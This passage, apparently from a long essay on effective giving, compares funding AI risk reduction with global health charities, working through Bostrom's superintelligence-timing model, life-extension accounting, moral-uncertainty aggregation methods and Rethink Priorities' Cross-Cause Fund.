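The short waits depend heavily on the model's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 205 million deaths a year. But Bostrom also puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away, so far fewer would die during a few years of waiting than the model implies. With 0.76 percent in the formula, the threshold falls from 19 to 6 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would still launch at once. The wait from a starting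 risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about eleven years, though the true wait is probably a little shorter because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

Bostrom also considers cases where the rate of safety progress changes. Researchers may learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when they can study it directly, and more slowly once they have solved the easier problems. In many of these cases, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can test the system during the pause, the launch date should depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

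The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks both groups should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best date earlier.

He doesn't think any of this settles policy. The analysis leaves out future generations and possible digital minds, and it treats the launch date as something one person could choose. A real pause could come too early and discredit later pauses, or push development into military programmes or less careful countries. It could also let computing power pile up, making progress more sudden when work resumed.

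### What this does to the ranking

If averting a catastrophe gives 8.2 billion people 1,400 years each instead of 40, its value rises 35-fold, to about 11.5 trillion life-years. If a child saved from malaria still counts for 60 years, the break-even falls from 0.37 to 0.01 basis points per billion. At Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 basis points, AI work then beats bed nets by a factor of almost ten, instead of trailing them by a factor of 3.7.

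That gain shrinks quickly under less favorable assumptions. If a good outcome has only a 10 percent chance of bringing such lifespans to everyone, each person has 176 years at stake and the break-even is 0.08. A 3 percent discount rate shrinks the gain even more, making 1,400 expected years worth only 1.8 times as much as 40 in Bostrom's model.

Counting life extension also means counting the harm from delay, which matters more for donors who fund AI work. If aligned superintelligence would soon stop most deaths, each day of delay deprives about 170,000 people of the chance at a much longer life. A billion dollars of bed nets saves 200,000 people. An AI project with the same budget would cancel out that much good if it delayed a successful launch by about 28 hours.

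The next table applies this to a billion dollars of AI work that removes 4 basis points of risk, in line with several published estimates. It assumes that superintelligence is near and will very probably go well, and that saved children live to benefit from it, so every life counts equally.

| Effect on the launch date | Present lives gained or lost through timing | Total, including 3.3 million from lower risk | Compared with bed nets |
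|---|---|---|---|
| A week sooner | +1.2 million | 4.5 million | 22 times as good |
| None | 0 | 3.3 million | 16 times as good |
| A week later | −1.2 million | 2.1 million | 10 times as good |
| A month later | −5.1 million | −1.8 million | worse than doing nothing |

The two kinds of effect are hard to separate in practice. A reliable safety test could bring the launch forward by showing that a system is ready, while a campaign for a moratorium aims to delay it, but the delay may itself reduce the risk. For present people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.76 percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting a year is clearly worthwhile when the risk is 20 percent, because it removes two points, but not when the risk is 5 percent, because it removes only half a point.

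A donor who holds the total view would give little weight to the losses from delay, because on Bostrom's 2003 figures a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk justifies more than ten million years of it. If only present people count, and they stand to gain the long lives he describes, the same cut justifies a delay of only about 16 months. Donors who agree that AI risk comes first could therefore disagree about whether to fund a pause.

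### Objections to counting the extra years

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future people and most of what present people want. Many people care about the generations who will live after them and would not trade humanity's survival for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and thinks that old people who want to delay the launch of AI for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want to speed it up for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this comparison includes only people who are already alive.

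In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi notes that if only present people count, we should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life each. He also cites a poll in which most respondents would tolerate only a risk below 1 percent. In an exchange that Zvi reprints, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality.

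Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He wanted to study one part of a complicated ethics on its own, and the interests of existing people may deserve some weight even if other interests do too. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

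These objections are reasons for a donor to count future people, but if the donor has decided not to, the objections aren't reasons to exclude life extension. A donor who measures results in the remaining years of people now alive can't leave out 1,360 of those years just because including them leads to an uncomfortable conclusion. The donor can doubt that people will live those years, discount them, or adopt what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. Bostrom rejects that view because much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age is illness and loneliness, which the treatments might remove. But a donor who holds it has a principled reason to count only ordinary lifespans.

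A commenter on the paper raised a harder case. Suppose AI would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years, yet almost everyone would call the first outcome monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also thinks killing some people for the benefit of others may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. Both points seem right, but they mean that a higher total of expected life-years alone can't justify a gamble.

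Häggström adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, similarly complains that in the surgery comparison a planner decides whether and when to operate without considering what the patient wants. Bostrom expects the processes that decide the outcome to fall short of the ideal anyway, so he thinks the practical question is how to nudge them. That may be realistic, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

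Zvi calls the model's 1,400-year life expectancy a serious error, and several commenters found it arbitrary. This assumption affects some results much more than others. Lowering it to 200 years cuts the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never case from 97 to 80 percent. In the basic timing model, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, the same change lowers the threshold for launching only from 19 to 15 percent, and even a million-year life expectancy would not raise it above 20 percent.

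Other routes to a longer life matter more. Yudkowsky recommends cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, over gambling with everyone's life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer before launching superintelligence, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow. A commenter replied that the paper should have estimated how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. Bostrom does work through cases in which death rates drop before launch, and finds that it is then best to wait longer, but he doesn't say how likely those cases are.

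Death is also the worst outcome in the models, which several commenters disputed. If the people who controlled a superintelligence used it to dominate everyone else, others could live very long but very bad lives. A donor who thinks this likely should place less value on reaching superintelligence sooner, and would have more reason to fund work on who controls it.

### The value of saving a child if AI comes soon

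Short timelines might also reduce the value of global health work. Hazem, whose estimate of the value of an AI safety career was discussed under risk reduction, was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania choosing between that career and earning money to donate. He asked how much he would have to give to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as he would in AI safety.

He expected to graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, arrived around 2033. Because new researchers produce less than the average, he counted this as 1.7 years of full output, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. He also assumed that only 30 percent of his work would go undone without him.

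To count the people at stake, Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future people is then 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. He halved this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then added the people alive now to get about 90 billion. This total includes far more future people than Duffy's cut-off allows, but far fewer than Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Using it, he estimated that a career is worth $13.6 million in donations.

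Hazem then reduced the value of the donations for the chance that AGI comes soon. He considered three scenarios:

| By the end of the period | Probability | Value the donation keeps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived and gone well | 28.5 percent | 10 percent | 2.9 percent |
| AGI has caused a catastrophe | 0.2 percent | about 3 percent | close to 0 |
| AGI has not arrived | 71.3 percent | 100 percent | 71.3 percent |

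In the first scenario, AI soon ends poverty and malaria, so he treats the donation as largely redundant. In the second, a child saved at age two dies two years later instead of living another 58. Adding up the contributions leaves the donation with about 74 percent of its original value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to the equivalent of $5,400. Matching the career then takes $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years.

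Hazem acknowledges that his inputs are shaky. He misquoted Samotsvety's risk estimate and dated the team's AGI forecast to January 2026, when it was from January 2023 and a member of the team called it quite outdated. Correcting the risk from 0.75 to 25 percent makes the career look about 33 times as valuable, but it barely changes the 74 percent of its value that a donation keeps, because a donation keeps so little value in either of the first two scenarios. The timeline affects that share more. If AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving in the period, the donation would keep only about 46 percent of its value. The comparison also depends on counting the 90 billion people. A donor who counted only people alive today could match the career by giving less than $500,000 a year.

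The 10 percent in the first scenario is a bigger problem. AI that arrives in 2033 can't save a child who died of malaria in 2027. If bed nets keep her alive until 2033, the donation was not redundant, and she can benefit from whatever AI does for medicine. Hazem's discount makes sense for benefits that would come after AGI, such as the higher earnings that make up 20 to 35 percent of GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine in Nigeria. Losing all of those earnings in the first scenario would lower the donation's value by 6 to 10 percent rather than 26.

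The next table keeps Hazem's probabilities and counts only years of life. It changes what happens to the child if AI goes well.

| If AI goes well, the child gains | Expected years gained | Donation's value, compared with 58 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of 58 years (Hazem) | 43 | 74 percent |
| 58 years | 58 | 100 percent |
| 78 years | 64 | 110 percent |
| 1,400 years | 440 | 760 percent |

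An ordinary lifespan is enough to remove the discount, and the lifespan Bostrom uses makes the donation worth ten times what Hazem thought. Even the figure in the last row may be too low, because it includes no extra years for the child if AGI arrives after the early 2030s, when she would still be young.

Counting life extension for AI work but not for global health is therefore inconsistent, and it accounts for most of the shift in AI's favor. The final table compares the two approaches.

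| Years counted | Child saved gains | Catastrophe victim loses | Break-even (basis points per billion) | Result at 0.1 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifespans for both | 60 | 40 | 0.37 | Global health leads by 3.7 |
| Life extension for AI work only | 60 | 1,400 | 0.01 | AI leads by 10 |
| Both, with a 28.5 percent chance that the child benefits | 440 | 1,400 | 0.08 | AI leads by 1.3 |
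| Both, with certainty | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.24 | Global health leads by 2.4 |

In the last row, everyone who survives gains the same number of years, so the break-even returns to the one for present lives. The third row is more favorable to AI work because advanced AI would have caused any catastrophe that the work averts. Superintelligence is therefore near whenever the AI money makes a difference, whereas the child benefits only if superintelligence arrives in time.

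Even that advantage shrinks if superintelligence is likely to come, but not soon. In the simple population used earlier, a quarter of the people now alive would die within 20 years, but nearly all the children saved today would still be living. If life extension were certain to arrive after 20 years, the break-even would be 0.33 basis points, not far below the 0.37 for ordinary lifespans.

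## Which unit should decide when they disagree

How often the units disagree depends on how much risk a billion dollars removes. At 4 basis points, AI work beats bed nets whether a donor counts present lives, life-years or the whole future, so the choice of unit hardly matters unless the donor takes the Epicurean account of death seriously. At Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 basis points, global health leads by a factor of 3.7 in life-years, but AI work leads by a factor of 5,000 if the donor counts the whole future and 10¹⁴ people are still to come. A donor who accepts the lower figure and isn't sure whose lives count needs a way to decide between these results.

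### Two views and $10 million

Suppose a donor with $10 million thinks it 90 percent likely that only present lives count and 10 percent likely that everyone who will ever live counts. These probabilities are the donor's credences. The table gives the lives saved, assuming 0.1 basis points per billion and 10¹⁴ people still to come.

| | $10 million to global health | $10 million to AI work |
|---|---|---|
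| Only present lives count (90 percent) | 2,000 | 820 |
| Everyone counts (10 percent) | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Average, weighted by credence | 2,000 | 1 million |

The simplest rule is to act on the view that seems most likely, which sends all of the donor's money to global health. This rule ignores how much is at stake if the other view is right. Its result also depends on how finely the donor divides the views. Someone with 40 percent credence in counting the whole future, 30 percent in counting present lives and 30 percent in counting remaining life-years would give everything to AI work, even though they have 60 percent credence in views that favor global health. If they treated present lives and life-years as two versions of one view, they would give everything to global health.

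A donor can instead weight the scores by credence and add them up, as in the last row. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. AI work then scores 500 times as high as global health and gets the whole $10 million. It would still get everything if the donor's credence in the whole-future view were only 1 in 8,500. With 10²⁴ future lives, a credence of 1 in 85 trillion would be enough. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* calls this problem fanaticism, because one extreme view decides how the whole budget is spent.

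Bargaining avoids that result. It treats the views as delegates in a "moral parliament" who have to agree on a budget, with influence in proportion to their credences. In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, the delegates choose the split that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, with each gain raised to the power of that view's credence. If *x* is the share that goes to AI work, the product is very nearly:

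**(2,000 − 1,180*x*)^0.9 × (10,000,000*x*)^0.1**

This is largest when *x* is about 0.17, so AI work gets $1.7 million and global health gets $8.3 million. By the present-lives delegate's count, that split saves 1,800 lives out of a possible 2,000. AI work gets more than 10 percent of the money because that delegate thinks AI work is 41 percent as good as bed nets, and so loses little when money moves from bed nets to AI work.

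The split still changes with evidence about risk. At 0.2 basis points per billion, the AI share rises to 56 percent, and at 0.01 it falls to just over 10 percent. Above the present-lives break-even of 0.24, the delegates agree and everything goes to AI work.

However, the size of the future doesn't affect the split. If the donor learned that 10²⁴ people were still to come instead of 10¹⁴, the whole-future delegate's scores would all be ten billion times as large, but the donor would still divide the money the same way. A defender of bargaining can say that this is the purpose of the method, but it looks like a serious flaw to a donor who thinks large stakes should count for more.

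The outcome also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. The calculation above assumes that nobody would then spend anything. If each delegate would instead spend its own share, $9 million would go to global health and $1 million to AI work. The delegates would keep that split, because any change would make one of them worse off. Changing this assumption moves about $700,000, while switching between adding up and bargaining moves more than $8 million.

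### How matching the scales changes the sum

The calculation that allocated everything to AI work assumed that saving one life today is worth the same on both views, but it isn't obvious what would make this true. Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) quotes MacAskill's doctoral dissertation, which separates two problems. The first is when moral theories can be compared and what makes those comparisons true. The second is what someone should do when the theories can't be compared.

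The next table shows how much the answer can depend on this. Each row assumes that a different thing is equally valuable on both views. It then lists the credence in the whole-future view above which adding up value across the two views favors giving everything to AI work.

| Equally valuable on both views | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| Saving one life today | 1 in 8,500 |
| The best use of the $10 million, compared with doing nothing | 37 percent |
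| The difference between the two causes | 50 percent |
| Averting extinction | 59 percent |

The donor in the example has a credence of 10 percent, so only the first match favors AI work, and under the other three all the money goes to global health. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, has a chapter on statistical ways of putting theories on a common scale. One method gives every theory's scores the same variance. With only two options, this makes the difference between them the same under every theory.

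Matching two views at one life today seems the most natural choice when they differ only over who counts. Both hold that saving a child from malaria matters, and the whole-future view counts future people too. But this match also lets a tiny credence in the whole-future view decide the ranking. Donors who measure outcomes as a share of future value have in effect matched at extinction, perhaps without noticing, because that unit gives every averted extinction the same score, however many people the future would have held.

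### The Cross-Cause Fund

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to apply these methods. It pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds. Two work on global health and development (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animal welfare, and three on catastrophic risks, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2 percent of the effective altruism movement's spending on prioritisation research in 2025 went to comparing causes.

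The launch version of the model works in four steps:

1. Researchers simulate what each fund achieves with more money, and how quickly its returns diminish. They divide the results into six periods: 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and 500+ years from now. They also score them under eight attitudes to risk.
2. Each of 14 worldviews converts the results into a single number. A worldview sets the value of other benefits relative to one human life-year, a weight from 0 to 1 for each period, and an attitude to risk. It also sets a discount on causes other than AI, in case an AI catastrophe cuts their benefits short.
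3. Nine methods of combining worldviews, Nash bargaining among them, each divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After every step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money.
4. The final allocation is an average of the nine results, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method.

Expressing everything in human life-years is like setting the scales so that one life today has the same value on each. The far future can then dominate any method that simply adds the scores. Rethink Priorities warns in its *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* that extinction-risk work can score in the trillions or higher per $1 million in distant periods, while near-term global health work scores in the thousands.

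The running example shows the effect of the period weights. A million dollars of bed nets buys 12,000 life-years, all within the next century. At 0.1 basis points per billion, a million dollars of AI work reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. The table is based on the assumptions that the population stays at 8.2 billion for 500 years and that everything after that is worth a trillion life-years, the low end of what the guide describes.

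| What the worldview counts | AI work, life-years per $1 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 3,280 | Global health leads by 3.7 |
| Everyone, for 100 years | 8,200 | Global health leads by 1.5 |
| Everyone, for 500 years | 41,000 | AI leads by 3.4 |
| The same, plus later years at a millionth of full weight | 1 million | AI leads by 87 |
| Everyone, for ever | 1 trillion | AI leads by 83 million |

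A weight of one millionth on the last period is enough to turn a close result into a clear lead. A reader asked whether the fund's model was this sensitive to the difference between a weight of zero and any positive weight. Rethink Priorities said that it could be, and that the variety of worldviews limits the effect. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30 percent of the credence, ignore everything more than a century away.

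Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* starts with a donor like the one in the table's last row, who cares only about humans, counts effects in every time period and is risk-neutral. For this donor, AI work leads by so much that its returns would have to fall many millionfold before global health received anything.

Attitudes to risk can cancel even a gap of that size. The "upside skeptical" profile gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1 percent weight at the 99th, and none above the 99.9th. If all of a fund's benefit came from the best 0.5 percent of simulations, almost none of it would count under this profile. The "downside critical" profile multiplies harms by five. A project with a 60 percent chance of removing a basis point of risk and a 15 percent chance of adding one would normally score 0.45, but it scores −0.15 under this profile.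 As in Duffy's 2023 results, someone with a risk-averse worldview may reject some catastrophic-risk funds however much they value the distant future.

According to a commenter, 46 percent of the money was to go to animal welfare at launch, which left 54 percent for the two global health funds and the three catastrophic-risk funds. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation, because that split depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

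Donors who disagree with the fund's assumptions can enter their own in the Donor Compass, a free online tool that runs a version of the same model. Its short form has four questions, and an advanced mode shows every input, including the weight on each period.

The version of the model in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* combines worldviews in six ways, down from nine at launch, and its reference unit is a year lived with disability. More important for choosing between AI work and global health, it now separates the life-years that a fund saves from those it "enables", meaning years lived by people born later. At launch, donors with a person-affecting view could exclude future people only by giving no weight to distant periods. That still counted babies born in the next few years, and it treated these donors like people who ignore the far future because they think nobody can predict it. The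 model now has separate settings for doubts about predicting the far future and for the chance that effects fade over time.

### What critics dispute

One commenter on the launch liked the work but worried about the makeup of the research team. Building a model like this takes perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. By the commenter's count, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health.

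Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the commenter had misjudged the team. The project's leader began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, he had helped start a global health charity, and the organisation's global health staff had commented on the assumptions. He accepted that "personnel is policy" applies to some extent to work this complex, but asked critics to name specific choices that looked biased. That is a fair request, though few donors have the time to check a model of this size. Davis agreed that it would help if other groups built rival models. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy and three other organisations behind the funds it recommends. It says it plays no part in their grantmaking.

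Critics have also found problems with the 40 percent discount for AI, which is meant to cover both the chance of extinction and the chance that AI makes other charities' work redundant. Davis said he chose the number by informally asking several people in cause prioritisation and AI, some of them at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. In the running example, the discount lowers bed nets from 12,000 to 7,200 life-years per $1 million. This moves AI work from slightly behind to slightly ahead under a worldview that counts everyone for 100 years.

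The full model's results change much less. Davis reported that raising the discount to 90 percent adds little money for AI work and lowers the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Under a cautious worldview, work with a low chance of success remains unattractive even when every other cause looks worse. Like Hazem's discount, this one may also reduce the value of lives saved before advanced AI arrives by too much.

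The estimate for GiveWell's fund has a different weakness, because the model based it on the average value of GiveWell's 2025 grants. A critic pointed out that GiveWell funds projects down to a minimum standard, so an extra dollar probably buys something close to that minimum. Duffy agreed that the model may well have overstated the value of an extra dollar, and said the team would look into it before making more grants. She would not guess how a correction would change the split, but all else equal, it would favor AI work.

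The model also simplifies moral theories. One commenter's credence in consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) was far below the model's 60 percent, and he found that the model left out his preferred theory, which is based on duties. Rethink Priorities says its non-consequentialist worldviews are only stand-ins for what such theories would recommend, because the model has to give every option a single number.

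This makes a split stated to the nearest percent look more certain than it is. Rethink Priorities accepts this and says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible, but it publishes one because a range doesn't specify how to divide a donation. That is reasonable for a fund, which has to allocate its money. But a donor who wants to know which cause is better needs to see how much the split changes with the inputs, and Rethink Priorities was still preparing a detailed analysis of that when it answered these questions.

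### Whether to concentrate or diversify

Many donors think they should give everything to the best cause. Investors diversify because a large loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps, but in charity the thousandth child saved matters as much as the first. A small gift also barely changes a cause's marginal returns, so if one cause is best for the first dollar, it is normally best for the last. In the two-view example, a donor who scales the two views' scores to match at one life today, then adds them, would see the bargained split as giving up 83 percent of the expected good.

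Rethink Priorities is "highly skeptical" of giving everything to one cause. It argues that doing so requires extremely high confidence about moral weights, risk and the effects of our actions. Its *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* adds that the evidence behind philosophical conclusions of this kind is generally weak.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favor diversifying, though. A donor who is 99 percent sure that only present people count can still give everything to AI work if she adds up value across views, weighted by her credence in each. A credence of only 1 in 8,500 in the other view is enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to combine views. In its essay, Rethink Priorities similarly says that methods of combining views "profoundly disagree" even when the beliefs and the facts stay the same. The forum version, *We should be more uncertain about cause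 prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, suggests that these methods may matter more than the moral theories.

Rethink Priorities responds to that disagreement by averaging the methods too, and recommends placing no more than half of one's credence in any one of them. In the two-view example, AI work gets nothing when acting on the most likely view, 17 percent of the budget under bargaining, and all of it under adding up. Weighting the three methods equally gives it 39 percent. Averaging prevents any one method from determining the whole budget, but it is itself a method of combining views, and someone who thinks adding up is correct has no reason to accept it.

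Rethink Priorities also points to diminishing returns, since the best use of the first $100,000 may not be the best use of the next $400,000. That is a good reason for a very large donor to diversify, but it is less convincing for the fund's first distribution, which Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, puts at more than $700,000. That distribution followed a split designed for $200 million, though it was smaller than one of the model's $2 million steps. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift forms part of a "megadonor" whose total spending is large enough for returns to diminish.

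A small donor can accept the bargained split as right for the community and still give to only one cause. Suppose the donor decides that AI work should get 17 percent of what everyone gives to the two causes, and finds that it already gets 40 percent. Giving the next $10 million entirely to global health would bring the total closest to that target. If AI work were getting only 5 percent, all of the money should go there instead.
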